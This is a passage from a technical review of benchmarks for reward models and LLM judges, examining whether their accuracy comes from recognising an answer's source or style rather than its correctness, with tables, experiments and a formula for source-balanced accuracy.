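| Abstracts by GPT-4 | 73% | 65% |

(The figures for people leave out the times they had no preference.)

Both descriptions were of the same product, so neither was the better buy. Judges chose GPT-4's version far more often than people did, and Laurito and colleagues conclude that the judges were biased. For abstracts, the gap between judges and people was only 5 to 8 points, and the researchers leave open whether the judges were biased, because GPT-4 may write better abstracts.

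The human comparison was small, and research assistants may not be typical shoppers. Length may also have affected the results. GPT's abstracts were at first two to three times as long as the human ones, so the researchers asked for a similar word count, but they describe doing this only for the abstracts.

The order of the options is a less serious problem. GPT-4 chose whichever product came first about 75% of the time, but the judges saw every pair in both orders, so this bias pulls the results towards 50%. The judges' real preference for machine text may therefore have been stronger than the table shows.

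Most of the preference was for machine text in general. Mixtral 8x22B wrote none of the descriptions, yet it chose GPT-4's over the human one 95% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4 itself. We can check for self-preference by applying the earlier calculation to the two GPT models. GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions over human ones 26 points more often than it chose GPT-3.5's over human ones. GPT-3.5 also chose GPT-4's descriptions more often than its own, but by only 15 points. The 11-point difference could be self-preference, although the order habit makes the figure rough. For abstracts, the two gaps are 17 and 18 points, so the same calculation shows no sign of self-preference.

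Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine judge models with 1 to 12 billion parameters compare human and machine summaries of the same articles. To control for length, they kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the summarizing models for about 100 words. They controlled for order by counting a choice only if the judge made it with the summaries shown in both orders.

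The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge preferred the machine's summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. The preference extended even to summaries by Gemma 3 1B, a tiny model.

It seems unlikely that such a small model writes better summaries than people, but Fang and colleagues did not have readers compare them. The human summaries came from existing datasets, while the machine summaries followed a prompt that asked for main points and key details, so the machine summaries may have matched the judges' criteria. Summaries with few words in common may also differ in content, so low overlap doesn't measure style alone.

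Fang and colleagues also had models rephrase some of the human summaries while keeping many of the long phrases. With summaries this similar, judges more often chose based on position, and Mistral 7B consistently chose the machine's version less than 25% of the time. Light machine rephrasing was evidently not enough to make judges prefer a summary in most of these comparisons.

### Learning which models usually win

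A reward model can also learn from its training data to favour particular writers. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for this in PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to 21 language models and rated their answers from 1 to 100. Users compared answers from up to four models in the first turn of a conversation, then two answers from the model they had liked best in each later turn.

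The researchers measured how much a reward model has to memorise each pair. They trained the same kind of reward model, built from Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 different selections of users. Each pair was in 20 of the selections and missing from the other five. Its counterfactual memorisation is

$$\text{CM} = \bar{p}_{\text{trained}} - \bar{p}_{\text{held out}}$$

where each $\bar{p}$ is the average probability that the reward models give to the user's actual preference, with the pair included in training or held out. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.85, the reward models could mostly work out the preference from other pairs. If they are 0.90 and 0.35, the reward models got it right only by memorising it.

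Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict these numbers from facts about each pair, such as which models wrote the answers, how much longer one was, and how strongly the user preferred it. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that went into it. The table shows the average size of each group's contribution in PRISM:

| Features | Trained pairs | Held-out pairs | Memorisation |
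|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The writers' identities mattered most in all three columns. The reward models never received the writers' names, so they must have responded to cues to who wrote each answer. However, this ranking depends on how we measure importance. By themselves, the writers' identities explained 27% of the variation on trained pairs, 12% on held-out pairs and only 2% in memorisation.

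The reward models consistently scored answers from some of the 21 language models higher than answers from others. In conflicting pairs, a favoured model wrote the rejected answer or a disfavoured model wrote the preferred one. The reward models did somewhat worse on conflicting pairs from their training data and much worse on unfamiliar ones. These results suggest that the reward models had learned whose answers were usually preferred and then memorised the exceptions.

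But the favoured models were also the ones that users liked. The reward models and the users ranked the 21 models similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.81 to 0.85 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A reward model that scored every answer on its merits would also rank the better models higher. Some of the exceptions would also be hard for it to predict, because a user's unusual choice may reflect personal taste or a careless rating.

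One result hints that source may have influenced the reward models more than it influenced people. Verhoeven and colleagues ranked the 21 models by the average score of their preferred answers, and again by the average score of their rejected ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 for the reward models' scores and 0.69 for the users' ratings. This difference could also have arisen because the users' ratings were noisier. The researchers say that their results are associations and do not show what causes a reward model's scores.

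They also report that the reward models did worse when the same language model had written both answers, particularly on pairs from the training data. In PRISM, pairs by the same model come from later turns, so they differ from the other pairs in more than who wrote them. Reward models can learn without any differences between writers. One model wrote all the answers in another dataset, Community Alignment, and reward models trained on it still reached 69% accuracy, compared with 63% for those trained on PRISM.

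A reward model that prefers answers from language models it saw in training could score higher on any benchmark that uses answers from those models. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on data very different from their training data, for example by leaving some language models' answers out of training and using them in the test.

### Judges and their own writing

GPT-5.5 did better on a test it had written itself. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model write pairs of conversations based on the same documents, with a deliberate flaw, such as a self-contradiction, in one conversation of each pair. A judge has to choose the better conversation, find the turn with the flaw and identify the type of flaw. The researchers tested 21 judges, then tested them again on new conversations written by Claude Opus 4.7.

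| Judge | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the test | Rank when Opus 4.7 wrote the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979, which is high enough that none of them can have moved more than four places relative to the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the 19, so there is little sign that Opus's gain extended to the whole Claude family. The new test also can't just have been easier or harder overall, because that would not have moved GPT-5.5 down and Opus up.

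GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations in every pair, so it can't have succeeded by choosing its own text over someone else's, although Tang and colleagues call the result self-preference. More likely, a judge recognises flaws more easily when it wrote them. If GPT-5.5 applies a particular standard for evasiveness, it will write evasive answers that fit that standard and then recognise them easily. GPT-5.5 also checked the original pairs, and 379 of 1,200 failed, which may have removed many pairs that it would have judged incorrectly.

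Using the same writer for both texts in a pair stops a judge from choosing by source, but it doesn't make the test equally fair to every judge, because a judge can still benefit from being familiar with that writer.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the opposite possibility, that judges are worse at finding their own mistakes. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, wrote solutions to short programming tasks. Some of their programs passed the original tests but failed a stricter set. Each model then rated its own programs. DeepSeek rated a correct program above a faulty one 61.7% of the time, and MiMo did so 63.9%. On programs by a much smaller model, the rates were 89.4% for DeepSeek and 78.6% for MiMo.

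Zhang had each judge rate the other's programs too, to test whether the judges overlooked their own mistakes in particular or whether a strong model's mistakes are harder for anyone to find. MiMo did 2.5 points worse than DeepSeek on DeepSeek's programs, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.0 points worse to 4.0 points better. DeepSeek did 4.8 points worse than MiMo on MiMo's programs, and the interval again included zero. Both sets of programs were hard for both judges to rate, so most of the original gap probably came from the programs.

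Zhang registered the DeepSeek comparison before collecting the data, and judged the result unresolved. The interval is too wide to rule out a small disadvantage in judging one's own work. DeepSeek might also tend to miss its own mistakes but make up for it by being the better judge of the two. The test can't detect simple favouritism, because if a judge gave each of its own programs an extra point, the correct and faulty ones would stay in the same order.

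In a separate experiment, Zhang told the judges who had written the code, sometimes falsely. DeepSeek became relatively harsher on its own faulty programs when told it had written them, and relatively more lenient on MiMo's when falsely told it had written those. These claims had no detectable effect on MiMo's judgments. Neither judge seemed to favor its own work, but Zhang cautions that DeepSeek's response may have depended on differences between the two sets of programs rather than on whether the claim was true.

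Zhang also describes a 2025 experiment by Mahbub and Feng, who altered answers to hide who had written them. Judges' preference for their own answers fell at first, then returned as the researchers removed more of the differences in style, possibly because a judge tends to agree with an answer it would have given, however it is worded.

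## Comparing answers with the source held fixed

If a reward model gets part of its accuracy from recognising the writer, it should do worse when both answers come from the same writer (premise 5 of the source-detection argument). Large drops of this kind exist, but their cause is hard to identify because pairs by a single writer usually differ from other pairs in other ways too.

Contrast sets are an attempt to change one thing at a time. Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, which proposed that dataset builders make small edits to their test examples, usually so that the correct label changes. If a film review calls the plot gripping, an edited version might call it tedious, with the rest unchanged. On a reward benchmark, the right and wrong answers in a pair correspond to the original review and the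 edited one.

### Getting a right and a wrong answer from one writer

One method is to ask a language model the same question many times. Suppose it answers the question about the $80 shirt 32 times, getting $100 in 20 answers and $96 in the other 12. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, and the builder pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. The incorrect answer contains a mistake the model really makes, because nobody asked it to make one.

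Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, held the source fixed in the correctness part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They took questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. For each question, they collected 32 answers from one of four language models. They dropped questions that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, which left 2,555. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer for each question.

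For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues built 350 pairs of answers, with both answers in each pair coming from GPT-4o. Their automatic checker sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong because of its format, so a judge could have spotted the "wrong" answer by its layout. To prevent this, they had GPT-4o-mini check the answers too and removed those on which the two checks disagreed.

A benchmark builder can also start with a good answer and insert an error. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for chat questions. For a prompt about what happened to Schrödinger's cat, GPT-4o correctly answered that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The researchers then gave GPT-4o 23 examples of how to corrupt a text and asked it to corrupt this answer. The short version of the result changes only "superposition" to "entanglement". People checked that the original answer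 was right and the corrupted one wrong.

Only RM-Bench's 129 chat prompts have planted errors. For its 529 mathematics and 228 code prompts, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and checked the answers. For the 284 harmful requests among the safety prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer, so the source differs within about a fifth of RM-Bench's pairs. In these pairs, though, as in RewardBench's refusal pairs, the label is obvious from whether each answer refuses or complies.

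Even a single writer can produce a long answer and a short one, so RM-Bench also controls style. GPT-4o's usual answers are long and contain Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the Markdown from every answer, then had it summarise the plain text. Each right and wrong answer now exists in three styles, which gives nine comparisons for each prompt:

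| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the richer style in an easy comparison, and the wrong answer does in a hard one. A reward model that judged answers only by style would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 0% on the hard ones and about 50% on the normal ones, for an average of 50%.

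In the cat example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to an otherwise identical incorrect one with "entanglement" in it. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect sentence raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

### How much style moves the score

The first four rows below are historical and date from 2024. The last two come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B and then tried to remove its preference for rich styles.

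| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B (2024) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
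| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Skywork's accuracy fell by 42 points between the easy and hard comparisons. Both comparisons use the same prompts and, apart from what a summary leaves out, the same right and wrong content, so harder questions can't explain the fall. SOLAR did better when the right answer was the plainer one. BTRM showed the opposite pattern, but the two models' averages are almost the same.

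The grid measures the effect of style rather than authorship, because GPT-4o wrote or rewrote nearly everything in it. But style is one of the main ways to tell writers apart, and Sun and colleagues' classifier could usually identify the model from formatting alone. If a benchmark paired right answers from a model that uses a lot of Markdown with wrong answers from a terse one, Skywork's easy score would predict its performance better than its normal score would.

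Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected the reward model's errors on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then retrained the model with more weight on pairs that raised hard accuracy and lowered easy accuracy. Hard accuracy rose by 14 points and easy accuracy fell by 14. Normal accuracy didn't improve, so the new model relied less on style but was no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the styles matched. The researchers had used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

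The newest reward models do much better. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an RM-Bench average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The average weights easy, normal and hard accuracy equally, so the model's hard accuracy must be at least 78.4%, even if it scored perfectly on the other two. The 2024 Skywork model of the same size had a hard accuracy of 46.6%. According to Wang and colleagues, developers trained the V2 series on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million.

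### Accuracy on pairs by a single model

PPE allows a better comparison with the first RewardBench than RewardMATH did, because it reports accuracy on single pairs, while RewardMATH compared one right answer with nine wrong ones. PPE and RewardBench both take their mathematics questions from MATH. The main difference is that in PPE the same language model wrote both solutions in a pair.

| Reward model (2024) | RewardBench: person against machine | PPE: one model wrote both |
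|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 71% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 70% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 95.1% | 70% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 73% |

These falls of 22 to 28 points are what we would expect if much of the RewardBench score came from recognising human solutions. However, PPE kept only questions that the model answered inconsistently, and PPE's wrong answers may contain subtler mistakes. The reward models may also have seen some of RewardBench's pairs before. Tan and colleagues suggest this as the likely reason for RewardBench's very high reasoning scores, since many developers train reward models on PRM800K, the dataset its faulty solutions come from.

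An experiment by Malik and colleagues avoids part of the problem. They trained reward models from the same base model with the same settings, changing only the preference data, and later tested them on both benchmarks. This time the scores cover each benchmark as a whole:

| Training data | First RewardBench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu, first run | 78.8% | 60.8% |
| Tülu, second run | 78.7% | 58.8% |
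| Skywork | 87.1% | 59.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 60.8% |

Switching from the Tülu data to the Skywork data raised the RewardBench score by about eight points but did not change the PPE score. If PPE's pairs differed only in being harder for every reward model, we would still expect a better model to do somewhat better on them. The model must therefore have learned something from the Skywork data that helps on RewardBench but not on PPE. That could be a preference for certain writers, but it could also be an improvement in safety and in noticing off-topic answers. Malik and colleagues found the Skywork data particularly helpful for both, and RewardBench tests both while PPE's correctness sets do not.

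On JudgeBench, five leading reward models scored between 59% and 64% in 2024. With only 350 pairs, differences that small could be chance. More recent scores are much higher:

| Model | RewardBench 2 (chance is 25%) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 73.1% | 70.1% | 62.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
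| RM-R1 (32B) | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | 82.9% | 84.2% | 85.2% |

GPT-4o wrote both answers in all 350 of the original pairs, so a reward model that scores 80% on them is not recognising the writer. The reward models in the first and third rows are the same size and come from the same developer, so the 18-point improvement is hard to attribute to source detection. High accuracy in the best current reward models therefore no longer depends on the answers having different writers.

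RM-R1's 56.1% may look worse than it is. Tan and colleagues' rule for judges that compare two answers directly is to run them twice, once with the answers in each order, and count an inconsistent choice as wrong. A judge that guessed each time would score 25%, while a reward model would score 50% by guessing because it scores each answer separately.

### Eight ways to spoil a video

The most thorough test that separates the source from other properties is for video. A video reward model scores a clip for how well it fits a prompt and how good it looks, and the source of a clip is the generator, the model that made it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, started with clips from one generator and spoiled each in a known way, so the original is always the preferred clip and no one has to label the pairs. The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 1,000 pairs for each of eight changes:

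| Change to the original clip | Same generator? | Best reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut into six segments and reordered | Yes | 60.8% | 100% |
| Frames held, so that motion stutters | Yes | 71.6% | 93% |
| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | Yes | 84.7% | 100% |
| One detail of the prompt changed | Yes | 78.9% | 98% |
| 8 rendering steps instead of 50 | Yes | 80.5% | 84% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | No | 76.3% | 98% |
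| Weaker generator | No | 89.6% | 98% |
| Weakest generator | No | 81.6% | 100% |

(People rated only 45 pairs for each change.)

Reordering a video's segments keeps every frame and changes only the order of events. People noticed the change every time, while VideoReward, the best of nine reward models, chose the original in 60.8% of pairs. Giving VideoReward more frames raised this only to 66.1%. A reward model of the same size that Li and colleagues trained on such pairs reached 84.9% on new prompts, so a model of this size can learn the task.

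To see whether a different generator makes the task easier, we can average the results by type of change:

| Reward model | Motion changed (3 tests) | Prompt or rendering changed (2 tests) | Different generator (3 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 72.4% | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| PickScore | 55.8% | 73.0% | 81.3% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 50.5% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 54.6% | 74.3% | 77.6% |
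| VideoScore v1 | 54.8% | 65.1% | 78.2% |

Eight of the nine reward models, all except VideoReward, did worse on the five tests that keep the generator fixed, taken together, than on the other three. But most of the gap comes from motion. UnifiedReward-Flex judged motion very poorly, but it spotted a changed prompt or low-quality rendering almost as well as it spotted a weaker generator. PickScore looks at frames one at a time, so it can't detect their order. Its failure on the reordered clips therefore doesn't mean that it relied on the source in other tests.

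Holding the generator fixed reveals a weakness that ordinary benchmarks hide. Clips from different generators usually differ in visual quality as well as motion, so a reward model can pick the better clip without judging its motion. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between how the nine reward models ranked on reordered clips and how they ranked on any of five published benchmarks. One of the five, GenAI-Bench, ranked the reward models in exactly the same order as the test with a weaker generator.

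They also repeated for video the kind of test that Yang and colleagues ran on EmoPrefer. Their predictor uses only the names of the two generators, not the clips, and picks the generator that beat the other more often in a separate part of the data.

| Benchmark | Generators | Names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
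| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The generators' names predicted people's choices better than VideoReward did on all three benchmarks, and better than any of the reward models did on VBench-2.0. A reward model clearly beat the names only on GenAI-Bench. Premise 3 applies here too. The generators differ greatly in quality (on VideoGen-RewardBench, the best won 81% of its comparisons and the worst 17%), so a reward model that judged every clip fairly would also favour the better generators.

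VideoReward's low score on VBench-2.0 may come from what it learned about particular generators. It had trained on clips from two of the four generator families in that benchmark and had never seen the other two. Li and colleagues compared how often each generator won according to people and according to VideoReward's scores:

| Generator | Win rate in VideoReward's training data | Win rate with people | Win rate with VideoReward |
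|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 59.3% and 80.9% (two other versions) | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| CogVideo | 44.8% | 28.1% | 40.9% |
| Sora | Not included | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | Not included | 47.6% | 41.1% |

VideoReward overrated both of the familiar generators and underrated both of the new ones. It gave CogVideo a win rate close to the one in its training data, although people now liked CogVideo much less. VideoReward seems to have carried over a ranking of generators from training to a benchmark where it no longer fits. If the reward model were mostly guessing, every win rate would move towards 50%. That could explain the figures for CogVideo and Sora, but not those for Kling and HunyuanVideo, which moved away from 50%. The comparison covers only four generators, and Li and colleagues put the probability of this pattern arising by chance at one in eight.

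### When fixing the source made no difference

The best evidence against premise 5 is in an appendix to the RewardBench 2 paper. Malik and colleagues built that benchmark from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and drew answers from 20 language models and some human writers.

For the factuality subset, the researchers asked models for ordinary answers and for answers with subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of one right and three wrong, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. They built some sets by drawing answers at random from the whole pool and others by taking all four answers from the same model. They found no clear difference in difficulty between the two kinds of set, and reward models' scores on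 the different versions of the subset correlated at above 0.85.

This rules out the simplest version of premise 5, that taking answers from different models always makes a benchmark much easier. It also makes it unlikely that the mixture gave some reward models a large unfair advantage on these questions. Malik and colleagues used the random method in the final benchmark.

But recognizing the source helps little when answers are mixed at random. Suppose model A gets 80% of questions right and model B gets 60%. If we pool their answers and draw one right and one wrong answer at random, A will have written 57% of the right answers and 33% of the wrong ones. A rule that always picks A's answer, and guesses when both have the same writer, would score only 62%. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the rule "choose the human text" scores 100%. A reward model that responded strongly to source could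 lose a lot of accuracy on those pairs if both answers came from the same source, but almost none on the factuality subset.

The paper also doesn't give the scores for each version, so we can't tell how large a difference would have counted as clear. The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because including a few very bad reward models can make any two benchmarks appear to agree. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested on several benchmarks, scores on the first RewardBench and PPE's correctness sets had a correlation of 0.97. Three of those models were intentionally made bad by training them on reversed labels, and without them the correlation is about 0.65.

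Malik and colleagues did fix the source in one subset, precise instruction following, where the prompt might ask for an answer without the letter "u". A poor answer that obeys such a rule is not obviously better than a good one that breaks it, so they took all four answers from the same model to keep the general quality similar. This may be one reason Ravuru and Srivastava found no surface patterns there. The leading reward models all scored lowest on this subset, but that may not be because the source was fixed, since checking for a missing letter is hard for a language model whoever wrote the text.

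### Planted errors and natural ones

The factuality experiment shows that contrast sets also have a problem. The subset was hardest when all the wrong answers contained natural mistakes, and reward models identified wrong answers more easily when Malik and colleagues had told a model to make errors. A model that plants an error may choose an odd one, or state it in a way that doesn't fit the rest of the answer. Frick and colleagues similarly object that planting errors influences what the mistakes look like, so they differ from the mistakes a reward model has to judge in use.

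The size of a planted flaw also affects accuracy. Li and colleagues made one set of flawed clips with 8 rendering steps and a milder set with 16. Eight of the nine reward models were 7 to 14 points more accurate on the 8-step clips. A benchmark builder can therefore raise or lower accuracy on same-source pairs by choosing how severe the flaw is, so a gap between two benchmarks may reflect that choice.

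### What rewriting adds

Rewriting an answer to match another in style can also change its content. In the short version of RM-Bench's cat example, the right and wrong answers differ by one word. In the detailed version, only the right answer gives the date of the thought experiment and Schrödinger's nationality. With Markdown, the right answer also describes a Geiger counter and a hammer, which the wrong one omits. A reward model could choose correctly because the right answer is more informative, without detecting the physics mistake in the wrong one.

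The right and wrong answers don't match perfectly in length either. In RM-Bench's chat section, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351. That would lower the accuracy of a reward model that scores longer answers higher, even in the "normal" comparisons, which are supposed to be neutral.

A rewriter also adds its own style to the text. Suppose we want to know whether a reward model gives long answers higher scores. We take a person's long answer, which scores 5.0, and have GPT-4o shorten it. The short version scores 4.6, but it now also sounds like GPT-4o. The reward model may score that style higher, in which case the 0.4-point drop understates the effect of length.

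RATE, a method that David Reber and colleagues proposed in 2024, deals with this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o would expand its short version back into a long one, and we would compare the two rewrites instead of comparing one with the original. If the second long version scores 5.5, length adds 0.9 points, and GPT-4o's style had been hiding more than half of the effect. This works only if the rewriter changes other things by about the same amount in both directions. If GPT-4o adds useful explanation whenever it expands a text, RATE will count that as an effect of length.

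Researchers could use the same procedure to test whether a reward model favours GPT-4o's style over a person's. They could rewrite an answer into one style and then into the other, so that both versions have been through the rewriter. But one rewriter would be imitating both writers, and its imitation of a person might still read like machine writing.

Wu and colleagues' reWordBench reverses the idea of a contrast set by rewording prompts and answers from the first RewardBench, with typos or paraphrases for example, in ways that should leave the better answer better. A reward model that judged correctness should give nearly the same results as before, but some strong reward models do far worse, as mentioned in the discussion of scores below chance. Losing source cues could explain part of the drop, since a paraphraser replaces some of each writer's habits with its own. But losing a useful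 cue would only bring accuracy down towards 50%. If accuracy falls well below that, the new wording must be making the model favour wrong answers, which is a different fault from recognising the writer.

### Cues that survive in same-source pairs

Even when the same writer produces every answer, the right and wrong ones can differ in ways unrelated to correctness, such as length. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that favours longer answers. It scored 46% across PPE's correctness sets and 31% on the programming questions. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore score about 69% on programming. Of the 15 reward models and language-model judges in the same comparison, only Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B did better, with 74%. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 44%, possibly because it favoured long answers in a set where the shorter ones tend to be right.

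*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in PPE, where more verbose answers were less likely to be preferred. Cao and colleagues had 21 language-model judges compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail, and then used each dataset's labels to learn how much weight to give each attribute. On their sample of RM-Bench pairs, several judges' weighted attributes predicted the labels almost perfectly, which Cao and colleagues put down to clear differences in style.

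Style shouldn't predict the labels in RM-Bench's full grid, because every style appears equally often on the right and wrong sides. A preference for one style gains as much on the easy comparisons as it loses on the hard ones. Style could predict the labels only if the sample contained unequal numbers of easy and hard comparisons. A researcher who takes a single pair per prompt, instead of all nine comparisons, can therefore lose RM-Bench's protection against style.

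### Harder for other reasons

To make JudgeBench difficult, Tan and colleagues kept questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. They expected a model that can't reliably answer a question to have trouble judging answers to it. When they asked four language models to solve the questions as well as judge the answers, each model's two overall scores were usually close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. This suggests that JudgeBench scores depend largely on whether a judge can solve the problem, so a low score there doesn't mean the judge has lost a cue it relied on elsewhere.

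Difficulty also depends on which model wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues made a second set of 270 pairs with answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes JudgeBench as containing both sets. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, 53.9% against 56.6%, so Claude's mistakes were probably harder for both judges to find. Although both answers in every pair come from the same model, Claude's scores on the two sets differ by almost 20 points, nearly as much as the falls between RewardBench's mathematics pairs and PPE's.

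## Estimating how much of an accuracy score comes from source

A fall in accuracy from one benchmark to another is a poor measure of how much source contributes, because many things can make pairs harder. Comparing aligned and conflicting pairs within a single benchmark is safer. If a reward model does much better on the aligned pairs, a benchmark of mostly aligned pairs will give it a higher score than an even mix would, and we can calculate the difference.

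### Giving both kinds of pair equal weight

Let $a$ be the source-label alignment, $P$ the accuracy on aligned pairs and $Q$ the accuracy on conflicting pairs. The reported accuracy weights $P$ and $Q$ by how many pairs of each kind the benchmark happens to contain:

$$\text{reported accuracy} = aP + (1-a)Q$$

Source-balanced accuracy is the plain average, $(P+Q)/2$. Subtracting it from the reported accuracy gives

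$$aP + (1-a)Q - \frac{P+Q}{2} = \left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)(P-Q)$$

We multiply the amount by which the benchmark's alignment exceeds 50% by the reward model's advantage on aligned pairs. If either number is zero, the reported and balanced scores are equal.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs and 90% alignment. A reward model gets 855 of the 900 aligned pairs right (95%) and 55 of the 100 conflicting ones (55%). Its reported accuracy is 91% and its balanced accuracy is 75%. The 16-point difference comes from source, and equals (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.95 − 0.55). A second reward model with the opposite preference, right on 55% of aligned pairs and 95% of conflicting ones, would have the same balanced accuracy but a reported accuracy of 59%.

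The 16 points depend on the benchmark as well as the reward model. On a benchmark with 50% alignment, the first model would score 75% and the difference would be zero, although the model would respond to source just as strongly. The gap $P-Q$, here 40 points, is therefore worth reporting next to the balanced score.

With more than two writers, the analyst has to decide which writer in each pair is the usual winner. Yang and colleagues compared the writers' overall win rates on EmoPrefer, while Li and colleagues used the two video generators' head-to-head record. Both teams calculated these records from other parts of the data. Otherwise, each pair's result would count toward choosing its own usual winner, and a small benchmark would look more aligned than it is.

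If we again treat EmoPrefer's F1 scores as rough accuracies, the trained audio-visual judge has a balanced accuracy of about 57%, nearly ten points below its overall score.

The calculation requires separate counts for the two kinds of pair. If 90% of pairs are aligned, a published overall accuracy of 91% could correspond to any balanced accuracy from 55% to 95%.

### How many pairs source decides

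The 16-point difference doesn't tell us how many pairs the reward model decided by source. To estimate that, we have to assume something about how source and judgment combine. In the simplest mixture, the reward model picks the usual winner in a share $s$ of pairs without judging the answers. It judges the rest, and is right with probability $c$:

$$P = s + (1-s)c, \qquad Q = (1-s)c$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $s = P - Q$, or 40% in the example. Then $c = 0.55/0.60$, or about 92%. On this reading, source determines the choice in 40% of pairs, and judgment is right on about 92% of the rest.

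This relies on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that source determines the verdict equally often in aligned and conflicting pairs, that it always favors the usual winner, and that judgment is equally accurate on both kinds of pair.

Psychologists have argued about a similar calculation for decades. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) reviews Larry Jacoby's attempts to separate automatic from deliberate uses of memory. In one experiment, people read a list of names that were not famous and later judged whether various names were famous. Those who had been distracted while reading called the listed names famous more often, because the names seemed familiar, than those who had paid full attention and could remember where they had seen them. Familiarity and memory of the list pointed to different answers, much as source and correctness do in a conflicting pair.

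Jacoby later developed the process dissociation procedure to estimate the two influences. Balota notes that it requires strong assumptions, such as that the two processes are independent, and that these assumptions have been controversial.

The order of the two processes matters too. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* uses a version in which the deliberate process comes first and the automatic one acts only when it fails. Applied to a reward model, judgment would settle a share $C$ of pairs correctly, and source would influence the guess on the others. If $g$ is the share of those guesses that go to the usual winner, then

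$$C = P - (1-Q), \qquad g = \frac{1-Q}{1-C}$$

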